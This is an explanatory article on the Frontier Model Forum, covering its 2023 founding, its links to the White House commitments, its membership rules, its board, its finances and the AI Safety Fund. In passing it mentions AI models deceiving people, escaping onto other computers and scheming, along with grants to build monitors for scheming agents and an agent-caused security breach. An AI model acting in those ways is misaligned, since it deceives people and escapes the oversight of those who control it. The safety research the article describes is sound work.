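# The Frontier Model Forum and industry self-governance of advanced AI

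## What frontier models and self-regulation meant in the summer of 2023

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded on 26 July 2023 to develop safety practices for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and to share information about their risks. It is an example of industry self-governance, or self-regulation, in which companies set and follow rules for their own conduct, alone or together, without a legal duty to do so. Advertisers, toy makers and video-game publishers have long had such schemes, which tend to raise the same dispute over whether voluntary rules prepare the way for a law or make legislators feel less need to pass one. The stakes are unusually high with AI because some of the developers themselves warn of harm on a very large scale.

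### Frontier models and their risks

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject, whereas older AI systems usually did one job, such as recommending videos. In the summer of 2023, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Newer models have since surpassed all three, so they no longer count as frontier models.

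Researchers defined frontier models differently. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) loosely defined them as models that come close to or exceed the average abilities of the most capable existing models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The paper required this difference because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined them as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, so that precautions could begin before anyone had shown that a model had such abilities. Others, including the Forum, have since written their own definitions. Legislators in California and New York chose a measurable threshold, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports is 10^26 arithmetic operations of training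 in both states.

Many proposals for AI rules at the time sorted systems by their use. The European Union's draft AI Act, for example, listed "high-risk" applications. Shevlane and colleagues objected that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities is a risk even in a harmless-looking setting. A homework chatbot might be classed as low-risk even if its underlying model can explain how to make a pathogen more lethal. They listed nine abilities to watch for, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons, and escaping onto other computers. By "extreme" risks they meant damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Such damage could come from people misusing a model, or from a model using its abilities harmfully without being asked to.

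Developers first train a model to predict the next word of a text, at ever larger scale, and then find out what abilities it has, rather than choosing them one by one. Anderljung and colleagues noted that some language models became able to unscramble words or answer questions in Farsi quite suddenly as they grew, but other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Models can also spread beyond their makers' control. In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and within a week users had posted it on several public websites.

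The evidence on how dangerous models already were in 2023 was mixed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, expert testers probed it for help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, putting the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. It also gave useful information about companies that might sell equipment in breach of US export rules. But many answers were too vague or inaccurate to use, longer ones contained more errors, and the testers could not get the model to engineer a new biochemical substance. GPT-4 could also draft phishing emails and explain some software vulnerabilities, but it was worse than existing tools at finding new ones.

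Anthropic's chief executive drew a graver conclusion from a six-month study with biosecurity specialists. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in causing biological harm, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating the trend, he saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years unless developers put safeguards in place. Outsiders could not check the study because he gave only a coarse summary in public and offered the senators private briefings. The forecast's timing looks reasonable in hindsight, since Rijo notes that OpenAI rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology at its launch in August 2025. However, that rating is OpenAI's own, on its own scale, and does not measure actual attacks.

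### From company policy to statute

In *Regulation's Four Core Components* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, divides every kind of regulation into four parts: a regulator, a target, a command and a set of consequences. On this account, self-regulation differs from government regulation only in who the regulator is. An industry body can impose rigid technical requirements, while a government can simply tell firms to write a plan. It is therefore useful to ask who fills each role in a scheme. The table lists four common arrangements, in order of increasing government involvement.

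| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks compliance | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own policy | The company | The company, or an auditor of its choice | Only the company's own management |
| Industry association | The member companies together | The association, or nobody | The association, typically by criticism or expulsion |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | The organisation, under a government agency's eye | The organisation's own staff, with the agency checking them in turn | The organisation, with the agency behind it |
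| Statute | The legislature, often with an agency to fill in the detail | A government agency | The agency and the courts |

A company policy is the quickest form of self-regulation to write and the easiest to change. In AI, this kind of policy is called a frontier AI framework. It states which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Anthropic published an early example in September 2023.

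An industry association can bring competitors up to a common standard, but only those that join. The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) lists the common problems. Founders may weaken the rules to attract members. Firms that stay outside avoid the cost of compliance but still benefit if the scheme prevents government regulation. Without monitoring, members have little reason to comply. British payday lenders adopted industry standards in 2012, and a government survey the next year found that they did not fully comply. Other schemes rely partly on government enforcement. The National Advertising Division, which polices US advertising on the industry's behalf, can refer a company that ignores its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Most of the OECD study's 23 cases had never been independently evaluated, and the selection left out areas where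 self-regulation had not worked, so its findings on the benefits deserve more caution than its list of problems.

A supervised SRO deals with free riders by making membership hard to avoid. The OECD found that in financial services, governments can require a firm to join a scheme to get a licence, and can revoke its licence if it breaks the scheme's rules. The American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry still pays for and staffs much of its own policing, which risks regulatory capture, where the rules or the regulator come to serve the industry instead of the public.

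A statute binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agree to it. Rules can also shift between voluntary and mandatory over time. The Toy Industry Association wrote a safety standard for toys in 1976, and in 2012 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission made its successor mandatory. Rules can just as well move the other way or stay as they are. The OECD observes that industries have frequently started their own schemes in response to the threat of government regulation.

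### The White House commitments of 21 July 2023

Five days before the Forum's launch, President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Analysts at the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) judged that this short list took in most of the actors with the relevant expertise. The companies made eight voluntary commitments, public promises that no law obliged them to make. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups them under safety (1 and 2), security (3 and 4) and trust (5 to 8). In plain words, the companies promised to:

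1. test models by internal and external red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, for the ability of models to copy themselves, and for societal harms such as bias;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against hackers and insiders;
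4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. develop watermarks or similar means by which users can recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of significant new models;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

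The last of these required almost no change from the companies, since building and selling such systems was already their business. The second matters most for the Forum. Its heading commits signatories to "Work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about "trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards". The text below the heading is firmer. Signatories commit to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" in which to "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety". The word "adopt" makes this demanding, because companies must follow the standards as well as write them. The forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new abilities and threats, but it doesn't have to. Governments, civil society and academics take part "as appropriate". The promise has no deadline, no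 rule about who may join and no requirement that anyone outside the industry have a vote, so a company could keep it by creating a new body with its rivals or by joining an existing one.

The document names no inspector and no penalty. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards*, described the promises as often broadly worded and without any enforcement mechanism. For instance, the companies did not agree on a common set of tests or on how detailed their reports should be. Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some promises called for outside oversight without settling who would audit the companies or hold them to account. In the terms of the table above, the government had helped write the rules but left checking and punishment to the companies.

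The scope was also narrow. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then released, so they excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien noted further gaps. The companies had not agreed on when to let the public download a model freely, which Meta did with some of its most advanced models and most of the others avoided. Nor had they said how a bad red-teaming result should affect the decision to release a model. Ee and O'Brien did see one practical gain, which was that a White House endorsement of information sharing could ease researchers' worries that antitrust law might stop rival companies from cooperating on safety.

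The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The commitments could therefore remain voluntary indefinitely if no such regulations came. Ee and O'Brien thought it unclear whether the commitments would lead to regulation or block it. Eight more companies signed up in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

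Much stronger measures were under discussion in Washington at the same time. At a Senate hearing on 16 May, senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency for AI, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and there were calls for an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed an agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away", according to Cheddar's *ChatGPT's Chief Testifies Before Congress, Calls for New Agency*. In his more guarded written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capability, along with incentives to comply. Licensing can shut out newcomers, so it could also benefit the people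 asking for it, who already led the field. Two senators had a bipartisan bill to study whether AI could help in making bioweapons, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was pressing for quick legislation. The White House was drafting an executive order, according to its fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and its chief of staff said that it would ask Congress for more regulatory authority. In testimony on 25 July, Amodei went beyond the promises that Anthropic had made four days earlier. He suggested that Congress could make safety tests mandatory for all models and bar the release of any that failed, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. The next day Anthropic and three of the other signatories announced the Forum.

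## What four companies announced on 26 July 2023

The four founding companies issued a joint text. Google's blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, has the same wording as the copy from Anthropic (2023). The founders had settled a list of aims, a plan for the first year and a rule about who could join, but the Forum did not yet have a charter, agreed funding or a director.

### Aims and the first-year plan

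The companies gave the Forum four objectives:

1. advance research on AI safety, partly so that independent parties can evaluate models by standard methods;
2. identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and help the public understand the technology;
3. share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies;
4. support uses of AI against problems such as climate change, cancer and cyberattacks.

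For the first year they planned work in three areas: best practices, safety research and information sharing. The research plan named six topics:

- adversarial robustness, or how well a model withstands inputs that someone has designed to make it fail;
- mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers;
- scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot easily check themselves;
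- access to models for independent researchers;
- emergent behaviours, which appear in a model without its developers having aimed for them;
- anomaly detection, or spotting when a model behaves unusually.

The companies promised "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information, modelled on responsible disclosure in cybersecurity. In that practice, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and gives them time to fix it before telling the public.

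The companies' most concrete plan was a public library of tests and benchmarks for frontier models, which they said would be a strong initial focus. Progress was slower than the plan implied. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page has only two issue briefs from the first twelve months, one on red-teaming and one on measuring the computing power used in training, and no library of tests. The Forum published its early best practices for safety evaluations on 31 July 2024 and announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, 20 months after the launch.

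None of the three work areas served the fourth objective, on climate change, cancer and cyberattacks, and the Forum has since dropped it. The Forum's *Our mission* page now lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of safety and security, and facilitating information sharing. The only trace of the fourth objective is a remark that AI systems should stay safe so that they can meet society's needs. The Forum lost little by dropping the objective, since companies can build medical or climate tools without an industry body but need one to agree on common tests with their rivals. The Forum has also narrowed its focus from the "wide range of potential risks" its founders wrote of in 2023 to large threats to public safety and security, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and advanced cyber threats.

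### The promised institutions

The founders said that they would create an advisory board "over the coming months" to help guide the Forum's strategy, with members of varied backgrounds and perspectives. They would also establish a charter, governance and funding, led by a working group and an executive board. They planned to consult governments and civil society on the Forum's design in the following weeks, after the companies had already set its aims and membership criteria.

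Of these institutions, only the advisory board seemed open to outsiders, and the companies gave it no power to approve or block anything. The Forum started out like an ordinary industry association in that the companies did not say who would check whether members followed the best practices or what would happen to a member that ignored them.

### How the Forum answered the White House promise

The joint text does not mention the White House commitments of 21 July, although it credits the US government, among others, with important contributions to AI safety. But in those commitments seven companies had promised to create or join a body for shared safety standards, and five days later four of them created one. Ee and O'Brien thought the new body lent weight to the commitments.

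The Forum's objectives repeat some of the wording of the White House commitments. The Forum's fourth objective and the eighth commitment both list "climate change mitigation and adaptation, early cancer detection and prevention, and combating cyber threats". Both texts also refer to helping people understand the "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of the technology. The founders probably drew on the commitments when they drafted their objectives, which would explain why the Forum launched with an objective that it never turned into a programme.

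The founders went further than the White House commitments required on information sharing, which they made one of their three areas of work, but they promised less on standards. The commitments committed companies to adopting shared standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards agency, whereas the founders agreed only to identify best practices and support standards. A member could therefore take part in every Forum project without changing how it built or released a model, though its separate promise to the White House still applied.

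Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promise on 21 July but were not among the founders, and the announcement does not explain why. Ee and O'Brien found it unclear whether the three would join later, and suggested that they could still share information in a more limited or ad hoc way. The three could also turn to other bodies, including two that the founders praised: the Partnership on AI, which brings companies together with academics and civil society groups, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks.

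### Who counts as a frontier developer

The founders opened membership to organisations that developed and deployed frontier models, demonstrated a strong commitment to the models' safety, and were willing to contribute to the Forum's work.

The first criterion depends on the founders' awkward definition of frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, because a released model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed its own capabilities. Since members also had to deploy frontier models, no company could have met the criterion, including the four that wrote it. Even if each model is compared only with its rivals, only the most capable developer would qualify at any one time.

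The wording resembles the scope of the White House commitments. Requiring a model to be more capable than any already released made sense for promises about future models, but much less sense as a test of which companies were already at the frontier.

The Forum has since replaced the definition. For membership purposes, a frontier model is now a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", as measured by a range of conventional benchmarks or by assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum says it deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art to include more organisations that could contribute. A new model can therefore meet the definition while trailing the leading models by up to about a year.

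Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so it is a reasonable stand-in for the "range" of benchmarks in the definition. To apply the definition, one checks whether a developer's newer model scores higher than the best model that has been available for at least 12 months.

In late April 2026 the score to beat was 147.06, Epoch AI's score for OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025. By December 2026 it had risen to 153.99, Epoch AI's score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. The table compares Epoch AI's scores for three developers' spring 2026 models with both of these scores. Of these developers, OpenAI is a member of the Forum, while Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek are not.

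| Developer | Model | Score | Margin over the late April 2026 bar | Margin over the December 2026 bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.91 | +10.85 | +3.92 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.94 | +1.88 | −5.05 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.73 | +2.67 | −4.26 |

All three models met the Forum's definition of a frontier model in the spring. By December only OpenAI's still did, although none of the three had changed. A company that stops improving its models therefore loses its frontier status within about a year.

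The margins for xAI and DeepSeek are narrow. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for o3 reaches up to 148.51, while the ranges for Grok 4.3 Beta and DeepSeek V4 Pro begin at 146.24 and 146.94, so either model might be no better than o3. Scores from different dates also may not match exactly, because Epoch AI has changed the statistics behind the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the change.

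The December column also doesn't show whether xAI and DeepSeek would qualify today, because both have released newer models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, was comparing prices for Grok 4.5 in July. In October, Franzen (2026) mentioned a DeepSeek V4.1 model in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

The evidence is clearer for Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a proprietary American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The Forum's definition allows a delay about four times as long. Franzen also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook Muse Wonder, a new model from Meta, on Artificial Analysis's index, so for a time a company outside the Forum had a higher-scoring model than one of its members.

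The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so developers within roughly 14 points of the leader meet the 12-month rule. That is a generous limit, and the capability test alone cannot explain why the Forum has so few members.

The Forum's definition also does not specify which benchmarks count or whether a model must win on all of them, and this can change the result. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but lost 167 to 164 on software engineering. The 12-month condition applies only to the comparison models, so an applicant could in principle cite an unreleased model, whose scores outsiders cannot check.

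California, New York and European Union laws avoid such comparisons by setting fixed thresholds of training computation. Rijo puts the EU threshold at 10^25 operations. A fixed threshold is easier to verify, but it covers more companies as training runs grow. The Forum's definition keeps the group small because its standard rises as the best models improve.

### The safety record

The other criteria have also become more detailed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires evidence of a "track record of safety" in three parts. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must have processes for assessing models throughout their life that may lead it to delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and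 independent studies of AI's effects on society. Separately, it must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

These requirements are more specific than the "strong commitment" of 2023, but they mostly concern whether a company has certain documents and procedures. An applicant must show that its review process could stop a release, but doesn't have to show that it ever has. The criteria also don't limit what a member may release or how.

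OpenAI meets the documentary requirements fairly easily. It published the results of dangerous-capability tests when it released GPT-4, before the Forum existed, and it now rates its models on a published risk scale.

The evidence on xAI is mixed. It was among 16 companies that promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AI leaders pledge responsible tech development* (2024). In September 2026 it also signed a White House accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). These promises concern future conduct, so they are not a track record. But Forum members have made much the same promises, which suggests that xAI could at least put together a plausible application, though it may never have wanted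 to.

DeepSeek has a weaker case. It was not among the 16 companies in Seoul, although another Chinese developer, Zhipu, was. Absence from one pledge is weak evidence about a company's internal testing, but DeepSeek has also been accused of hostile distillation of American models, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one against the owner's terms. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, referred to these accusations in testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026 and said that hostile distillation made every other cyber threat worse (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Forum members share confidential information about weaknesses in their systems, and they would hardly want to share it with a company they suspect of copying them.

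### Members since 2023

The Forum's only expansion came on 20 May 2024, when it announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. They were two of the three White House signatories missing at the launch. The Forum said that both, like all members, had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. This test was looser than the 2023 one, since a company could pass it while still working towards its first frontier model. The current criteria are similarly flexible. They require the expertise and resources to "develop or deploy at scale", so they could admit a cloud company that mainly sells access to other developers' models.

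Meta's admission showed that members could hold very different views on how to release models, since the Forum had no common position on free downloads. Within days of joining, Amazon and Meta were among the companies in Seoul that promised to publish risk frameworks, so the Forum may have admitted them based on less formal documents.

Inflection also made the Seoul promise but never joined. On 4 June 2026, Meserole told Congress that the Forum had the same six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's membership page still lists these six, and its list of news and publications, which runs to the end of July 2026, has no membership announcement after May 2024.

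All of the Forum's members were among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments in July 2023. None of the eight companies that signed in September 2023 is a member, and neither are ten of the 16 that made promises in Seoul. The Forum has thus remained a group of large American developers, although others would pass its capability test.

Other groupings have since formed around different companies. Open Magazine lists six companies at the White House meeting on the September 2026 accord, including two that do not belong to the Forum, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. In July 2026, Nvidia led more than 30 companies in founding the Open Secure AI Alliance, after OpenAI's agents caused a security breach. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, noted that three of the Forum's four founders had not joined.

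## Who controls the Forum and who pays

The six member companies govern the Forum. Each appoints one director to the Forum's board, and their fees make up almost all of its income. This is the usual arrangement for a trade association, which is what the Forum is under US law.

### A trade association in law

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with an address in Palo Alto, California. It is exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce, rather than section 501(c)(3), which covers charities. ProPublica's *Economic Forum*, a page about an unrelated business league, gives the official purpose of 501(c)(6) organizations as "the improvement of business conditions". ProPublica's *Frontier Project Foundation*, a page about an unrelated charity, lists religious, educational, scientific and similar purposes for 501(c)(3) organizations,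 including "testing for public safety".

A charity must serve the public and may not operate for the private benefit of the people who control it, whereas a business league may openly serve the shared interests of an industry. Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxable income. Payments to a business league are not deductible as gifts, but a company can usually deduct its membership dues as a business expense. A charity can also lose its status if it lobbies too much, while a business league can lobby without limit on matters that affect its industry.

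Some of the Forum's work, such as its support for safety tests, resembles the charitable purposes on that list. But as a charity controlled and funded by a few rival companies, the Forum would have had to show that it did not mainly serve them. The Forum says it provides "public benefits related to AI safety and security", but its legal form does not oblige it to put those benefits ahead of its members' interests.

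### The board and the executive director

The Forum's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024 gives the most detailed account of how the members exercise control. It is available on Siviq, a website that republishes the returns of US non-profits. The Forum reported that it had one class of voting members, each of which could appoint one director. Nobody else appoints directors, and the board's decisions do not need anyone's approval.

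The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names the current directors, all of whom work for the companies that appointed them.

| Company | Director | Job at the company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
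| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

Most of the six directors work on policy or public affairs, and none has a title in safety research. The companies' technical staff contribute through working groups. Directors in policy and public affairs are well placed to say what their companies will endorse, but they probably have less influence over how the companies train and release models.

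Sellitto and Crampton have been directors since the Forum's first year, when Anna Makanju of OpenAI and Nicklas Lundblad of Google DeepMind were also on the board. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, left the board in October 2023. The Forum reported that each of these directors spent about an hour a week on its business and that it paid them nothing.

Chris Meserole works full-time as the Forum's executive director. According to The Decoder, he started in October 2023, after directing the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He is also the Forum's secretary and represents it in public, including before Congress. He answers to the board, so he works for the companies whose safety practices he is supposed to improve.

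According to the tax return, the Forum had five voting directors in June 2024. Only four were company appointees, so the fifth must have been Meserole. The annual report does not list him as a board member, and it is unclear whether he still has a vote. The return also described four of the five as "independent". On this form, that means roughly that the organisation does not pay the director or do business with them, so an employee of a member company can qualify.

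Under the Forum's conflict-of-interest policy, directors sign a yearly statement and some disclose their financial interests and family ties. This can reveal when a director steers a contract to a relative, but it does little about the larger conflict, which is that the directors' employers build the models for which the Forum recommends safety practices. In June 2024 the Forum also had no policy to protect whistleblowers. This mattered little when it had hardly any staff, but it would matter more if employees began handling confidential reports about members' models.

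### The missing advisory board

The Frontier Model Forum probably never set up the advisory board that its founders promised in July 2023. In September 2024 the Forum was still promising on its website a "global advisory board" with leaders from academia and civil society, but by September 2026 it had removed the promise. The annual report lists every director but no advisers, and does not mention an advisory board.

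Outsiders take part in some of the Forum's work. External biosafety specialists join its own experts in a working group that meets every two months, and their discussions have informed three of its papers. The Forum has also begun to ask for public comments. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites them on a new document until 21 December 2026, after which the Forum will review them "in consultation with our members". These channels let outsiders improve particular documents. An advisory board might have influenced which subjects the Forum took up, but the members have kept that choice to themselves.

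### Fees and spending

The Forum received $2,001,096 in the year to June 2024, of which $2,000,000 was membership dues. The annual report lists operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. The Forum's tax return labels the year to June 2024 "FY 2023", but the matching revenue suggests that the annual report labels the same twelve months FY2024.

The Forum does not publish its fee, but the figures suggest that each company pays $500,000 a year. Four members paying that amount would give $2 million, and six would give $3 million. At the end of June 2024, the Forum was also owed exactly $500,000, which would fit one member not having paid yet. Members must support the Forum financially for at least three years, which would cost about $1.5 million at this rate. For Amazon and Meta, which joined in May 2024, a three-year term would end in May 2027.

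These sums are tiny for the members. Microsoft spent $29.5 billion on research and development in the same July-to-June year, according to its annual report. That figure covers all its products, not only AI, but it works out to $500,000 about every nine minutes.

Meetings and guidance documents cost little to produce, and members also contribute staff time that does not appear in the Forum's accounts, so a small budget isn't necessarily a failing. But $3 million a year could not pay for regular inspections of six of the world's largest AI developers. Expulsion is usually an association's strongest punishment, but the Forum's dependence on fees weakens it, because expelling a member would cost the Forum about a sixth of its revenue.

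The Forum did not manage to spend its first year's income. It spent $1,026,420 and kept the remaining $974,676. The largest items were:

- $288,172 for officers and directors, of whom only Meserole drew pay;
- $202,278 for lawyers;
- $165,105 for advertising;
- $80,833 for other staff;
- $77,864 for other outside services;
- $73,882 for travel.

The Forum thus paid its lawyers more than twice what it paid its staff other than Meserole. It told the tax authority that it had spent the year developing its "foundational governing documents and policies", which probably explains much of the legal bill. Meserole arrived three months after the launch, and the first employee under him started in March 2024, which helps to explain why the Forum published so little in its first twelve months. The annual report does not give a later staff count. An accounting firm prepared the tax return, but the accounts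 had not been independently audited.

The annual report divides spending into three types, without giving a total for either year.

| Type of spending | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Administration | 42% | 35% |
| Development | 3% | 4% |

In the Forum's tax return, programmes covers writing papers and running working groups, administration covers hiring and setting up internal processes, and development covers membership fees and the process for admitting new members. If the return is for FY2024, the Forum spent about $565,000 on programmes that year. The FY2025 figure would be about $1.8 million if the Forum spent all its revenue, which it had not done the year before. One would expect this shift from administration to programmes once an organisation has finished setting itself up.

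### The AI Safety Fund

Most of the research money connected with the Forum has come from a separate source, the AI Safety Fund. The founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in October 2023 to support researchers outside the companies, at universities, research institutes and startups. AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024) reproduces the announcement, in which the sponsors put the initial funding at over $10 million. Besides Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the donors were:

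- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation;
- the David and Lucile Packard Foundation;
- Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google;
- Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.

The sponsors gave only the combined figure, so it is not clear how much of the money came from the companies.

The Meridian Institute, a non-profit that helps organisations work together on policy problems, ran the fund at first. The first round opened in April 2024 and gave $4 million to 12 recipients, who worked on biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

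Meridian invited proposals for a second round in late 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, one of these calls, limited projects to a year and $600,000. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. It awarded just over $5.2 million to 11 recipients that November, an average of about $473,000. They came from more than 100 applicants, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes. The grants went to, among others:

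- Apollo Research, to build monitors that detect when AI agents are scheming, using only their visible behaviour;
- the California Institute of Technology, to detect biological threats that imitate natural proteins;
- Morgan State University, to compare how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools;
- the University of Toronto, to study how groups of AI agents punish one another for breaking rules.

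The call had also covered synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), but none of the 11 project titles mentions it. The awards came about a year after the call, which is as long as the longest project the call allowed and slow for a field that changes so quickly. Meridian's closure probably caused some of the delay.

### What "more than $10 million" refers to

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page calls the fund a "$10 million+" initiative, while the Forum's annual report calls it a $12 million one. In that report, Meserole wrote that the Forum had "allocated more than $10m in funding" through its partnership with the fund, and he gave Congress the same figure in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026).

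The two rounds of grants total about $9.2 million of the fund's $12 million, leaving about $2.8 million outside both rounds. The Forum says it will spend the "remaining funds" on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. "More than $10 million" is therefore accurate for the fund's size but too high for the two rounds. "Allocated" could also include money set aside but not yet awarded, or the cost of running the fund, but the Forum has not published accounts that would show whether it does.

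Much of the money was not the Forum's own either. The Forum paid no grants from its accounts in the year to June 2024, when Meridian ran the fund, and philanthropists supplied an unknown part of the total. The whole $12 million would cover less than four hours of Microsoft's research and development at the 2024 rate, but it is still a significant sum for outside safety researchers. The fund received more than 100 proposals for 11 grants, so good projects could probably have used much more.

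### Independence and one result

While Meridian ran the fund, the call for proposals described the fund as "independent of its funders", stated that criticism of those funders would not rule out a proposal, and referred applicants to a conflict-of-interest policy. Since Meridian closed, the Forum, which the companies control, has managed the money for research into their products. The Forum reports a "rigorous review process" for the second round but does not name the reviewers. Nothing suggests that it has turned down critical work, and at least two of the recipients, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, specialise in finding flaws in leading companies' models. The weaker safeguards would matter most if a funded project's results embarrassed a member.

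SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with a grant from the fund. The test's 322 questions cover practical problems in laboratory work on viruses, such as those a researcher faces when an experiment fails. Virologists checked the questions, which combine text with original photographs and microscope images. The laboratory methods are "dual-use", meaning they serve ordinary medical research but could also help someone who wanted to cause an outbreak.

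This test is more demanding than one that asks for textbook facts, because much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in practical knowledge that people seldom write down. In the paper that introduced the test in April 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The result made it harder to dismiss the biological risk that Anthropic's chief executive had described to senators in 2023, but it does not show that o3 could guide a novice through building a weapon, since answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out.

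SecureBio provides the questions to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. This only partly fulfils the founders' promise of a public library of tests, although there are good reasons not to publish material about dangerous viruses. A second project, by Nemesys Insights, produced about 1,000 prompts for testing what models know about bacterial threats. At the time of the annual report, the prompts were still being reviewed for information that could be harmful to release. Both organisations received further grants in the second round.

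### Lobbying

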